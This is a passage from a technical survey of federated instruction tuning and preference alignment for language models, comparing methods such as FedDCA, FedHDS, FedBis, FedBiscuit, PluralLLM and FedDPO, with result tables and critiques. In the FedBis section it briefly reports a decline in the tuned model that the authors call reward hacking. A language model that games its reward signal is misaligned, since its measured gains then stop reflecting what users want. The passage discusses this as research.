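1. Each client computes embeddings of its instructions, groups them into clusters and uploads the cluster centres. With ten clients, the default is ten centres each.
2. The server starts with one centre per client. It tries replacing each chosen centre with other uploaded centres and keeps a replacement if the selection then covers the whole set of uploaded centres better.
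3. For each chosen centre, the server retrieves similar instructions from a public collection, leaves out those above a similarity limit, and sends the rest to a client.
4. The clients tune the model on their private and public examples together, with FedAvg or another federated algorithm.

The server receives no private text, although a cluster centre gives some indication of what a client's data are about. In the main experiments, each of ten clients had 100 private examples and received 1,000 public ones.

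| Training data | Medical accuracy (%) | Medical coverage | GSM8K (%) | Mathematics coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 70.6 | – | 23.3 | – |
| Private examples only | 68.4 | 0.699 | 47.5 | 0.787 |
| Private and random public examples | 71.3 | 0.794 | 47.4 | 0.865 |
| Private and public examples retrieved for each client separately | 72.2 | 0.883 | 50.9 | 0.897 |
| Private and public examples chosen by FedDCA | 74.5 | 0.935 | 52.5 | 0.932 |

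All the tuned models in the table used FedAvg. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 29.19%, which matches the difference in percentage points between FedDCA and the untuned model on GSM8K. On that benchmark, FedDCA scored 5.0 points above federated tuning on private examples alone and only 1.3 points above the strongest rival method. The comparison with separate retrieval is the most informative, since both methods give clients the same number of public examples. FedDCA's selection added 2.3 points in medicine and 1.6 in mathematics over separate retrieval.

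Coverage does not explain all the scores. LESS, which chooses public examples by comparing the gradients they produce, reached a mathematics coverage of 0.835. This is higher than the private examples achieved alone, yet LESS scored more than 4 points lower on GSM8K. The coverage formula measures how close the examples are to the field's topics, not whether their answers are right.

The experiments also test the method under favorable conditions, because the simulated clients' data came from the public collection on the server. A hospital's records may be much less similar to public medical questions. Wang and colleagues report that FedDCA also works when the server has no public data specific to the task.

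### Clients with few examples

A client with only a few dozen examples can quickly overfit them. If no suitable public data exist, the client can have the model generate more examples. *PPFedIT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), called FewFedPIT in earlier versions, proposes such a method. The client shows the global model eight of its own instructions and prompts it for new ones, then for responses. It discards any result too similar to its own examples.

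The client next tunes one copy of the model on its private examples and uses this copy to rate each synthetic pair by

$$\mathrm{IFS} = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)},$$

where $L(y \mid x)$ is the loss on response $y$ with instruction $x$ in view, and $L(y)$ is the loss without it. If the instruction lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.2, the ratio is 0.6. A vague response that would suit almost any request has a ratio near 1. The client keeps the pairs with the lowest ratios, tunes a second copy of the adapters on them, and uploads a weighted mix of the two copies. The mixing is also meant to make private examples harder to extract.

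The ratio measures relevance, so a false answer that fits its question can pass. *PPFedIT* reports an average improvement of 8.4% over its baselines, but when Wang and colleagues tested the method independently, it scored between 2 and 8 points below plain FedAvg on three of five tests and about the same on the other two. They suggest that the synthetic examples were too uneven in quality and too similar in content.

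### Selecting a representative subset

Other clients have the opposite problem, hundreds of examples that largely repeat one another. Training on all of them takes time and encourages overfitting to the client's narrow range of tasks. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, introduce FedHDS, which selects a small subset in two stages:

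1. The client runs each example through the model and records the internal signals at the last token, from every layer. It compresses these signals to two numbers per example, so that similar examples should lie close together on a flat map.
2. The client groups neighbouring points into clusters and sends the coordinates of each cluster's centre to the server.
3. The server clusters the centres from all participating clients. In each resulting group it selects the client centre nearest the middle, and it tells the clients which of their centres it has selected.
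4. For each selected centre, the client takes the nearest example from that cluster. It trains on these examples only.

The client stage removes near-duplicates from each dataset, and the server stage is meant to remove overlap between clients. The extra traffic is a few dozen bytes per client per round.

The server stage of FedHDS may miss overlap between clients' data. FedHDS compresses the signals with t-SNE, which places similar points near each other but gives the map no fixed axes. As Qin and colleagues describe it, each client makes a map from its own data alone, so two clients could place the same examples in different parts of their maps. Adding the server stage did improve the score in all six settings they tested, but it also reduced the number of training examples, in several settings to a third or less, and this reduction may explain some of the improvement.

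The researchers tested two models, DataJuicer-1.3B and LLaMA-3B, on tasks absent from the training data. With the Natural Instructions dataset, each of 738 clients had its own task. The researchers split the other dataset, Dolly-15k, among 200 clients in two ways. They measured Rouge-L, which compares the word sequence in the model's answer with that in a reference answer.

Qin and colleagues report that their method, using less than 1.5% of the samples, scored on average 10.72% higher on unseen tasks than FedIT trained on all the data. The mean Rouge-L score rose from about 29.9 to 32.9. FedIT had the best average among the full-data methods they consider practical for small devices, but it was not the best in every setting. The average gain over the strongest of these methods in each setting is 7.6%.

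Even a random subset does much of the work:

| Setting | FedIT, all data | Random 1.5–2% | FedHDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions, LLaMA-3B | 28.1 | 31.2 | 32.3 |
| Dolly-15k, more uneven split, DataJuicer-1.3B | 30.8 | 32.6 | 33.4 |
| Dolly-15k, more even split, DataJuicer-1.3B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 33.7 |

In these settings, random selection achieved between 47% and 74% of FedHDS's gain over FedIT. A likely reason is that FedIT trained for too long. In one run that Qin and colleagues plot, FedIT's loss on unseen tasks soon stopped falling while its training loss continued to fall. The scores come from the last round, so stopping FedIT earlier might have closed part of the gap. But FedHDS sets the subset size automatically, whereas random selection needs trials to find a good proportion.

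The time savings are more certain. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model on Natural Instructions, FedIT took more than eight days in total and FedHDS took about 11 hours. A variant that computes the map with a small GPT-2 model took about four hours, while random selection took more than five.

### Poor answers and unequal volumes

A representative subset can include bad examples. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that careless or garbled answers may form their own cluster, from which FedHDS would pick a representative. Filtering by quality is harder in a federation than in a central dataset because, as Ye and colleagues point out, nobody can see all the examples and set a common threshold. If every client keeps the better half of its data, a client with mostly good answers discards some of them, while a client with mostly bad answers keeps some of those. A shared scoring model with one fixed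 cutoff would apply the same standard everywhere, if it scores answers accurately in every client's field.

FedAvg's usual weights don't reflect data quality either. A client with 10,000 careless answers has ten times the weight of a client with 1,000 good ones. Duplicates also increase a client's weight. If a clinic has 100 examples and a bank has 9,900, the clinic's weight is 1%, but it would rise to 9% if the clinic's database stored every example ten times. FedHDS avoids this by weighting each client by the number of examples selected, although a client with no selected examples contributes nothing in that round.

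Even with clean data, a weight of 1% gives the clinic little influence on the global model. For example, an update that lowers the clinic's loss by 0.5 and raises the bank's by 0.006 changes the combined loss by $0.01 \times (-0.5) + 0.99 \times 0.006 \approx +0.001$, so it is a bad update under FedAvg's objective. This hardly matters if training on the bank's examples also helps the model learn what the clinic needs, and the clinic may then gain more from the federation than any other client. The low weight can do harm when the small client has a task of its own. The four-client test could not show this effect because all its clients had the same number of examples.

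Equal weights would give the clinic half of the influence, so its 100 examples, including any mistakes, would shape the model as much as the bank's 9,900. Weighting by the square root of dataset size is a compromise that would give the clinic about 9%. The right choice depends on whether the clients want the model to perform well on the average example or for the average client.

### Different prompts and opposed answers

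Different tasks need not conflict, because a model can adapt its answer to the prompt, giving one word for a headline and a worked solution for a word problem. With enough capacity and training, it could fit both clients' data, so the losses in the four-client test are in principle avoidable, for example with larger adapters or better ways of combining them.

More model capacity doesn't resolve the conflict when two clients give opposed answers to the same prompt. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so making one client's answer more likely leaves less probability for the other's. If the clients have equal weight and each always gives its own answer, the model with the lowest combined loss produces each answer half of the time. Better data selection cannot remove this conflict, because both clients' examples may be accurate, well written and representative of what they want.

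## Learning a shared reward model from client preferences

Preference pairs can contain the same kind of conflict, but a federation can still train a shared reward model to predict the clients' choices and use its predictions to tune a language model.

### Averaging a scalar reward model

The direct method uses FedAvg to train the reward model of ordinary RLHF. After the last round, the server uses the model to score new responses.

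Averaging the clients' models in every round keeps their rewards on roughly the same scale. If the clients trained separate models and the server averaged only their scores, a client whose model scored good and bad answers 10 points apart would outweigh one whose model scored them 1 point apart. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, keeps a separate reward model for each client and trains a router to pick one for each input.

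Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to the direct method in *On the Client Preference of LLM Fine-tuning in Federated Learning*, an early version of their paper on federated RLHF. They argue that differences in preference cause client drift, which slows training, and that the computation is heavy for a client's hardware. The loss for a pair of responses depends on the difference between their rewards, so the client has to run the model on both and keep the intermediate results of both runs until it has computed the gradient.

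### FedBis

Their alternative, FedBis, replaces the score with a choice. The client trains a binary selector, a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and outputs "A" or "B":

1. The client turns each preference pair into two records, one with the preferred response as A and one with it as B. A selector that always answered "A" would then be right only half of the time.
2. It trains the selector on these records with the usual classification loss and uploads the adapters.
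3. The server averages the adapters and starts the next round.
4. After the last round, the server takes prompts of its own, has the language model write two or more responses to each, and uses the selector to label every pair.
5. The server tunes the language model on the labelled pairs with DPO.

The clients take part only in the first three steps. They never run the language model that the server wants to improve, so a client can train a selector with 0.5 billion parameters for the benefit of a model with 7 billion. (A scalar reward model could be just as small.)

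The selector's memory savings depend on the length of the prompt. For a 300-token post with two 40-token summaries, a scalar reward model processes 680 tokens (340 for each summary), while the selector processes the post only once, for a total of about 380. For a 20-token question with two 300-token answers, the totals are 640 and 620, so the selector saves little. The selector also processes each pair in both orders, which brings the total for the summaries to about 760 tokens per pair in each pass over the data. It therefore reduces peak memory more reliably than total computation.

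Scores always put responses in a consistent order, but a selector may choose response A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its choice between two responses may also depend on which comes first, even if it was trained on both orders. The server could check for this by running the selector on each pair in both orders, but in the published procedure it labels each pair in only one order.

### Several selectors and a vote

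In FedBis, the tuned language model improves at first as the selector trains for more rounds, but may then get worse. Wu and colleagues call this reward hacking. However, the decline follows longer training of the selector rather than the policy, so overfitting to the clients' preference pairs is another possible cause.

Their second method, FedBiscuit, is meant to reduce both reward hacking and the conflict between clients. It trains $U$ selectors, each with its own cluster of clients, by minimising

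$$\sum_k p_k \min_{u} F_k(\phi_u),$$

where $\phi_u$ stands for the parameters of selector $u$ and $F_k(\phi_u)$ for its loss on client $k$'s pairs. Only the best-fitting selector counts for each client. The cluster sizes may differ by at most one.

Training begins with a warm-up, in which the federation trains the selectors one after another with FedBis, for 50 rounds each. All of them start from the same pretrained model and come to differ because the server draws different clients at random. The server then repeats the following cycle:

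1. It sends all the selectors to all the clients. Each client sets aside a few of its pairs for validation and reports its average loss on them for every selector.
2. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss. If a cluster is too large, the server moves the surplus clients to other clusters, where their loss is somewhat higher.
3. For the next 50 or 100 rounds, each client trains only its cluster's selector when the server draws it.

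When the server labels new pairs, every selector casts one vote and the majority decides.

Grouping requires every client to be reachable at the same time, but the extra traffic is moderate. With 53 clients, three selectors and seven groupings, the server sends 1,113 additional sets of adapters, compared with the 2,500 it sends in a full FedBis run with five clients per round.

The warm-up may be a weak basis for grouping clients by preference. A selector can fit a client well because the client trained it recently, or because the selector's training data covered the same subject matter. A client with cooking questions and a client with legal questions may both prefer short answers, but clustering by validation loss could still separate them.

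### Equal clusters and unequal groups

Wu and colleagues require clusters of equal size because a selector with few clients tends to overfit. Equal sizes also make the vote fairer in one respect, since two clusters of 5 clients each could otherwise outvote a cluster of 20.

Equal-sized clusters cause a problem when the real groups are unequal. Suppose that 24 of 30 clients prefer short answers, six prefer long ones, and the server trains three selectors, each on a cluster of ten clients. Two clusters can consist entirely of clients who prefer short answers. The third then contains the other four and the six who prefer long answers, so its selector leans only weakly towards long answers. If only four clients preferred long answers, their cluster would also contain six who preferred short ones, and all three selectors would probably favour short answers.

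A minority cluster loses the vote even when it is perfectly separated from the others. In the six-client example, the short answer wins two to one on every such pair, and the label records only the winner. DPO then trains on data in which everyone seems to prefer short answers. A minority cluster can influence the outcome only where the other selectors disagree.

Majority voting is much better at correcting selectors' errors than at representing minority preferences. If three selectors each mislabel 20% of the pairs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 10%. Selectors that start from the same pretrained model probably share some errors, which voting cannot remove. The vote also overrules a selector that represents different people just as it overrules one that is mistaken. FedBiscuit's two aims therefore conflict, because voting corrects errors best when all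 selectors learn the same preference, while clustering is supposed to make them learn different ones.

Later papers criticise this step. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) likens the selectors to a voting committee that supervises a single model. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that FedBiscuit enforces a consensus that the clients don't have. They call its reward model monolithic. This overlooks the separate selectors but accurately describes the labels that reach the language model.

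### The benchmark

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks. For summarisation, they used 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and treated each of the 53 human labellers as a client, with between 1 and 12,985 comparisons each. For question answering, they used 260,814 pairs of Reddit answers from the SHP dataset and divided them unevenly by subject among 200 simulated clients, with 260 to 4,393 pairs each.

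Only the summarisation clients correspond to individual people. In SHP, the better answer is the one that received more likes, so each client's pairs reflect the votes of many people. The researchers also assigned each question to only one client, so no two clients rank the same responses. The question-answering task therefore has data heterogeneity but no preference disagreement in the strict sense. Reddit communities may have different standards for a good answer, but the benchmark doesn't separate these differences from differences in topic.

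Training ran for 500 rounds, with five clients per round for summarisation and ten for question answering. Each client took 30 local steps in a round, on batches of 32 records. For summarisation, this comes to 2.4 million records, or about 13 passes over all the pairs in both orders. Clients with less data repeat it more often, because every client takes the same number of steps. A labeller with one pair would go over its two records 480 times in a single round and could easily overfit, although the damage would be small if the server weights clients by dataset size.

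The selectors were Qwen-2 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma (2 billion) and LLaMA-2 (7 billion). The server used them to tune Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B, both already instruction-tuned on Alpaca data. One baseline, FedAvg, trains the language model on the clients' data without DPO. The other, FedDPO, has clients run DPO on their own pairs, then averages the resulting models.

### Results on summarisation

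Auto-J, a language model trained to judge answers, compared the generated summaries of 6,553 posts with summaries written by people. The figures are the shares of posts for which Auto-J judged the generated summary better.

| Selector | Method | Gemma-2B (%) | LLaMA-2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before preference training | 67.27 | 76.79 |
| None | FedAvg | 28.66 | 28.23 |
| None | FedDPO | 49.03 | 77.02 |
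| Qwen-2, 0.5B | FedBis | 86.69 | 89.63 |
| Qwen-2, 0.5B | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 78.45 | 83.29 |
| Qwen-2, 0.5B | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 73.97 | 82.04 |
| Gemma, 2B | FedBis | 77.34 | 86.22 |
| Gemma, 2B | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 83.81 | 91.32 |
| Gemma, 2B | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 83.12 | 89.93 |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | FedBis | 82.56 | 91.87 |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 81.90 | 90.84 |
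| LLaMA-2, 7B | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 79.31 | 90.54 |

Every version of FedBis and FedBiscuit beat the model it started from, by 5 to 19 points. Larger selectors were not consistently better, which helps clients with weak hardware. The best result for Gemma-2B came from the smallest selector, and a Qwen-2 selector with 1.5 billion parameters scored 82.45% with FedBis, about 4 points lower than the 0.5-billion version.

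Wu and colleagues write that all the baselines fell at least 20% below the untuned model. That is true of FedAvg on both models and of FedDPO on Gemma-2B, where the win rate dropped by 18 points, or 27% of its starting value. It is false for FedDPO on LLaMA-2-7B, which had practically no effect, as the tuned model won on 15 more posts than the untuned one.

They attribute FedDPO's poor results to the source of its preference pairs. DPO works best when the responses it compares resemble what the model itself would write, but the clients' pairs come from other sources. FedBis instead compares responses that the model has just generated. One of their sample outputs suggests how this could matter. The server limits summaries to 80 tokens, and on a post about helping an old man change a light bulb, both the untuned Gemma model and the FedDPO version break off mid-sentence, while the FedBis and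 FedBiscuit summaries are complete. A selector given unfinished summaries can mark them as worse, and the model can learn to finish within the limit. The clients' pairs may contain few unfinished summaries.

A single sample cannot show how common the problem was, and the explanation does not cover LLaMA-2, which did not show the decline. FedDPO also differs from FedBis by averaging language models trained by different clients, while FedBis runs DPO centrally. Separating the two effects would require running DPO centrally on the clients' original pairs.

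It is also unclear how much the clients' preferences contributed. The summarisation selector's prompt already includes instructions to choose the more precise and concise summary and to disregard ones with irrelevant details. An untrained selector could follow these instructions to some extent. The results include no language model tuned with an untrained selector, so some of the gain may come from the prompt and from training on the model's own outputs.

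### Why clustering did not win

FedBiscuit beat FedBis by 4 to 6 points with the Gemma selector but lost with the other two. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to the labellers, who met occasionally to agree on what makes a good summary. If the clients share a standard, there are no preference groups for FedBiscuit to find. That would explain why it did not gain, but hardly why it lost by 8 or 13 points with the Qwen-2 selector.

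A possible cause is that each FedBiscuit selector receives much less training. The 500 rounds include the warm-up, which takes 150 rounds for three selectors and 250 for five. After the warm-up, the server updates selector $u$ by

$$\phi_u^{t+1} = \Big(1 - \sum_{k \in A_u} p_k\Big)\phi_u^{t} + \sum_{k \in A_u} p_k\, \phi_{u,k}^{t},$$

where $A_u$ is the set of clients from its cluster that the server drew in this round, and $\phi_{u,k}^t$ is the version that client $k$ returns. The weights $p_k$ add up to one over all 53 clients, so an average client has a weight of 1/53. Five clients shared among three selectors leave fewer than two for each, with a combined weight of about 3%. The selector moves only 3% of the way from its old parameters to the clients' new ones.

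If the experiments followed this rule as published, each selector received the equivalent of about 11 full updates in the 350 rounds after the warm-up, compared with 50 during the warm-up and 500 in FedBis. Most of the selectors' learning would then have happened before the first grouping. Five selectors would each receive even less training than three, and they did score lower in all six comparisons. Limited training would also fit FedBiscuit's success with the Gemma selector, if 500 rounds of FedBis were too many for that selector. The explanation is a conjecture from the formula, but the comparison may reflect the length of training as much as the value of clustering.

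### Results on question answering

The second test used the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from GPT-4, and the benchmark corrects the win rate for answer length. The FedBis and FedBiscuit rows show results with 44,578 prompts from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset.

| Method | Gemma-2B (%) | LLaMA-2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.40 ± 0.16 | 4.80 ± 0.41 |
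| FedDPO | 3.28 ± 0.23 | 4.98 ± 0.30 |
| FedBis | 4.58 ± 0.30 | 5.25 ± 0.32 |
| FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 4.03 ± 0.28 | 5.63 ± 0.34 |
| FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 3.85 ± 0.27 | 5.42 ± 0.35 |

For Gemma-2B, FedBis outscores both the untuned model and FedDPO by well more than the stated errors. For LLaMA-2-7B, the differences are small. The best version of FedBiscuit leads FedBis by 0.38 points, with an error of more than 0.3 on each figure, and leads the untuned model by only 0.83 points.

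Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that FedBiscuit is the better method for question answering. They also tried two sets of Reddit pairs, one made from two responses per question and the other from four. Across all three prompt settings and both language models, FedBiscuit beat FedBis in seven of 12 comparisons, about what one would expect from chance. In the abstract of an early version, they claim that FedBiscuit surpasses centralised training, but the later version's tables for the two tasks include no centralised model.

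### A test with real disagreement

Neither task can show whether clustering helps when clients have opposite preferences. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that guarantees disagreement. For each prompt, GPT-4o mini wrote two responses in contrasting styles, either elementary and PhD-level or humorous and serious. Each of the 40 simulated clients has a fixed preference on both contrasts, which gives four groups of ten.

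A single reward model trained with FedAvg chose correctly on 50.4% of the clients' test pairs, no better than guessing. Separate models for the four groups reached 92.2%. The single model was strongly biased: it was right about 20% of the time for one group and about 80% for another. If a server used such a model to label pairs, as in FedBis, it would train the language model against the preferences of some clients.

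These results support clustering when the server uses the reward model as it is. When each client first tuned the model on its own pairs, the single model did better, reaching 93.5% after ten local steps compared with 91.5% for the group models. Kim and colleagues found that the single model's advantage weakens when the groups are unequal in size, because the model is biased towards the larger ones.

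The group models had an advantage over FedBiscuit because the researchers trained them centrally and knew the true groups, which FedBiscuit would have to infer from validation losses. Good selectors also would not be enough to produce good labels. With one accurate selector per group, the vote between an elementary and a PhD-level response would be tied two to two, even if the two groups that prefer elementary answers had 30 of the 40 clients.

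### PluralLLM

A shared model can avoid this conflict if its input indicates whose preferences to predict. In *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), groups jointly train a predictor that takes a few of a group's past answers and estimates how that group would answer other questions. Two groups with opposite views can use the same parameters and still get different predictions because their past answers differ.

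The predictor comes from Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, who trained it centrally on opinion surveys. For each question, the data give the share of the group that chose each answer. The predictor works as follows:

1. A frozen language model, Alpaca-7B, turns each question with one of its possible answers into a vector.
2. For the example questions, the predictor receives each vector together with the share of the group that chose this answer. For the new questions, a zero takes the place of the share.
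3. A small transformer with six layers processes all of these inputs. The new questions can draw on the examples but not on one another, and the order of the examples makes no difference.
4. The predictor outputs a number for each possible answer, and a final step turns the numbers for each question into shares that add up to one.

Training repeatedly splits one group's questions at random into examples and targets, so the transformer learns to infer a group's views from whatever examples it receives. The transformer needs no further training for a new group. The group supplies some answers, and the transformer estimates the rest.

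Zhao and colleagues evaluated the predictor with an alignment score. For the international survey data, this score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the predicted and actual shares of each answer, averaged over questions. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of an even split when 60% of a group choose the first of two answers scores a little over 0.9. With data from 14 countries, the predictor beat the next best method by 8.4% on average. Training a separate reward model for each group on the same 15 or 20 examples did worse than fine-tuning the language model on them, probably because the reward model overfitted.

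For PluralLLM, Srewa and colleagues used the same countries and made each group a client. About eight groups trained the predictor, and the other six or so were used only for evaluation. In each of 1,300 rounds, every training group made six passes over its data, and the server combined the resulting models with FedAvg. The centralised version ran for 1,300 passes and updated the model after each group in turn. The results are averages over four runs.

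The paper reports that federated training converged 46% faster than centralised training, with a 4% higher alignment score and nearly the same fairness between groups. The 46% comes from comparing 634 federated rounds with 1,180 centralised passes, the points at which each loss came within the chosen margin of its final value. But 634 rounds contain 3,804 passes, so federated training needed about three times as much computation. It could still finish sooner if the clients trained in parallel and communication were fast.

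The unequal amount of training also makes the gain in alignment harder to interpret. The federated predictor made 7,800 passes in total and the centralised one made 1,300. The centralised version converged late in its run, so it might have improved with more training. The gain is also modest, at about 0.03, or 4% of Zhao and colleagues' centralised scores of around 0.8 on the international data.

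The fairness result is weak evidence that every group is well served, because the index can stay close to 1 even when one group is served badly. It equals $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the groups' alignment scores divided by their mean. If five groups score 0.8 and a sixth scores 0.6, the index is still 0.99.

PluralLLM predicts answers to multiple-choice surveys and does not tune a language model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) and *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) later use it to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. To handle written responses, the predictor would need comparisons or ratings from each group instead of survey shares. Zhao and colleagues describe how to adapt it to either kind of data, but their experiments cover only multiple-choice questions.

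The choice of clients also limits the privacy that PluralLLM offers. Each client is a country, and its data are the shares of respondents who chose each answer, so somebody must already have collected the individual answers. These shares reflect disagreement within the country, but the predictor cannot identify which residents hold which view.

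## Direct preference optimisation on clients

A federation can also align a language model without a reward model. Each client runs DPO on its own preference pairs, and the server averages the resulting language models. The server then does not have to label responses or tune the model, but every client has to train the full language model, whereas in FedBis it could train a much smaller selector.

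### The DPO loss and its gradient

For preference pairs $(x, y_w, y_l)$, DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(h_\theta)\big], \qquad h_\theta = \beta\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference model. The log-ratio $r_\theta$ measures how much more likely a response is under $\pi_\theta$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The margin $h_\theta$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios and acts as the reward gap between them. The Bradley-Terry model's $\sigma$ turns this gap into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs. Training starts with $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$,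 so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

The coefficient $\beta$ determines how far the model has to move. Suppose people prefer $y_w$ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The loss is then lowest at $h_\theta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one must rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. For two responses of 100 tokens each, this requires a change of only about 5% per token, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

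The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-h_\theta)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-h_\theta)$ is the weight of the pair. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −2, and 0.12 for a pair with a margin of 2. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight, and pairs that it already separates well get little. This ranking is relative to the reference model, so the margin can be positive even when the model is still more likely to give the rejected response.

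### FedDPO

Ye and colleagues introduced FedDPO, the federated version of DPO, as part of OpenFedLLM. They chose DPO over reinforcement learning because it avoids the separate reward-model stage and trains more stably. Stability matters in a federation because restarting a failed run involves all the clients. Every client starts from the same instruction-tuned model, which also serves as the reference. The rounds follow FedAvg with adapters, except that the selected clients train on the DPO loss. To calculate this loss, a client computes the probabilities of both responses in each of its preference pairs, once with the adapters and once with the reference model.

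The reference stays the same for all clients and in all rounds. If it differed between clients, even clients with identical preferences would train towards different models. For the pair with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, if client A's reference gives both responses the same log-probability, A's loss is lowest when the trained model gives the preferred response a log-probability 10 higher than the other. If client B's reference already gives the preferred response a log-probability 5 higher, B's loss is lowest when the trained model's difference is 15.

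Replacing the reference with the latest global model also moves the training target. If training reached its optimum before each replacement, the target would rise from 10 to 20 and then to 30, even though the preferences had not changed. The reference would no longer keep the model close to its instruction-tuned starting point.

A separate copy of the reference would add 6.7 gigabytes for a model with 6.7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each. A client that trains adapters doesn't need the copy, because switching the adapters off restores the original model. It can also compute the reference probabilities once and store two numbers per pair. The larger memory demand comes from training on two responses at a time, as with a scalar reward model. Ye and colleagues used an A100, a data-centre graphics card, for preference training and a consumer card for instruction tuning. But they also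 doubled the batch size to 32 and reported no memory measurements, so we can't infer from their choice of hardware how much memory DPO itself adds.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Ye and colleagues tested FedDPO on two public datasets. UltraFeedback has about 62,000 prompts, each with four scored responses from different language models. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became the rejected one. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness.

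The researchers divided each dataset at random among five clients. In each of 100 rounds, two selected clients each took 10 training steps on batches of 32 pairs. The base model had about 7 billion parameters and could follow instructions, but its training data had been filtered to leave it "uncensored". The results on UltraFeedback are below, with MMLU as a percentage and the other scores out of 10.

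| Test | Before preference training | Local | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD | FedAvgM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36.85 | 36.02 | 37.14 | 37.44 | 38.58 | 37.36 |
| Vicuna | 7.825 | 8.288 | 8.444 | 8.238 | 8.369 | 8.381 |
| MT-Bench, first question | 4.863 | 5.000 | 5.050 | 4.988 | 4.813 | 4.888 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up | 3.228 | 3.684 | 3.975 | 3.938 | 3.513 | 3.886 |
| MT-Bench average | 4.050 | 4.346 | 4.516 | 4.463 | 4.163 | 4.388 |

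For HH-RLHF, two tests measure harmlessness. HHH gives the model a choice of answers, and AdvBench measures how often it refuses harmful requests. Both scores are percentages.

| Test | Before preference training | Local | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD | FedAvgM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 67.24 | 74.14 | 75.86 | 72.41 | 75.86 | 77.59 |
| AdvBench | 15.58 | 31.35 | 39.04 | 19.23 | 44.81 | 42.88 |
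| MT-Bench, first question | 4.863 | 4.950 | 5.125 | 4.925 | 4.900 | 4.963 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up | 3.228 | 3.241 | 3.266 | 3.313 | 3.538 | 3.468 |
| MT-Bench average | 4.050 | 4.101 | 4.201 | 4.119 | 4.219 | 4.220 |

FedAvg beat local training on all ten measures. On UltraFeedback, SCAFFOLD scored below local training on all three MT-Bench measures, FedProx did on Vicuna and the first MT-Bench question, and FedAvgM did on the first MT-Bench question. These results, reported by Ye and colleagues, contradict their statement that every federated algorithm beat local training on UltraFeedback.

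Some of the leads are tiny. All the HHH scores are multiples of 1/58, which suggests a test of 58 questions. If so, FedAvg answered only one more question correctly than the local model. The gain on AdvBench is larger, from 31% to 39% of harmful requests refused, but even the best federated model refused fewer than half of them.

The federated models also trained on more data. Two clients taking 10 steps each process 640 pairs per round, or 64,000 over the whole run. If the local model took 1,000 steps with the same batch size, it processed 32,000. On UltraFeedback, it would then have gone through its own 12,400 pairs more than twice, while the federation went through all the clients' pairs about once. As in the instruction-tuning experiments, there is no centralised model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the federation achieved.

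Dividing the data at random gives all clients nearly the same mix of preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether clients benefit from combining similar data, not what happens when their preferences conflict. Giving some clients only the helpfulness comparisons and others only the harmlessness ones would have revealed more. FedDPO does not always help even in cooperative settings, as it lowered Gemma-2B's win rate in the FedBiscuit summarisation test.

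### Learning from single ratings

Many people rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. DPO cannot use such a rating alone, because it needs a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization for this kind of feedback. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

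Let $r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ measure how much more likely training has made a response. The losses for responses labelled good and bad are

$$\ell_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big)\big], \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big)\big].$$

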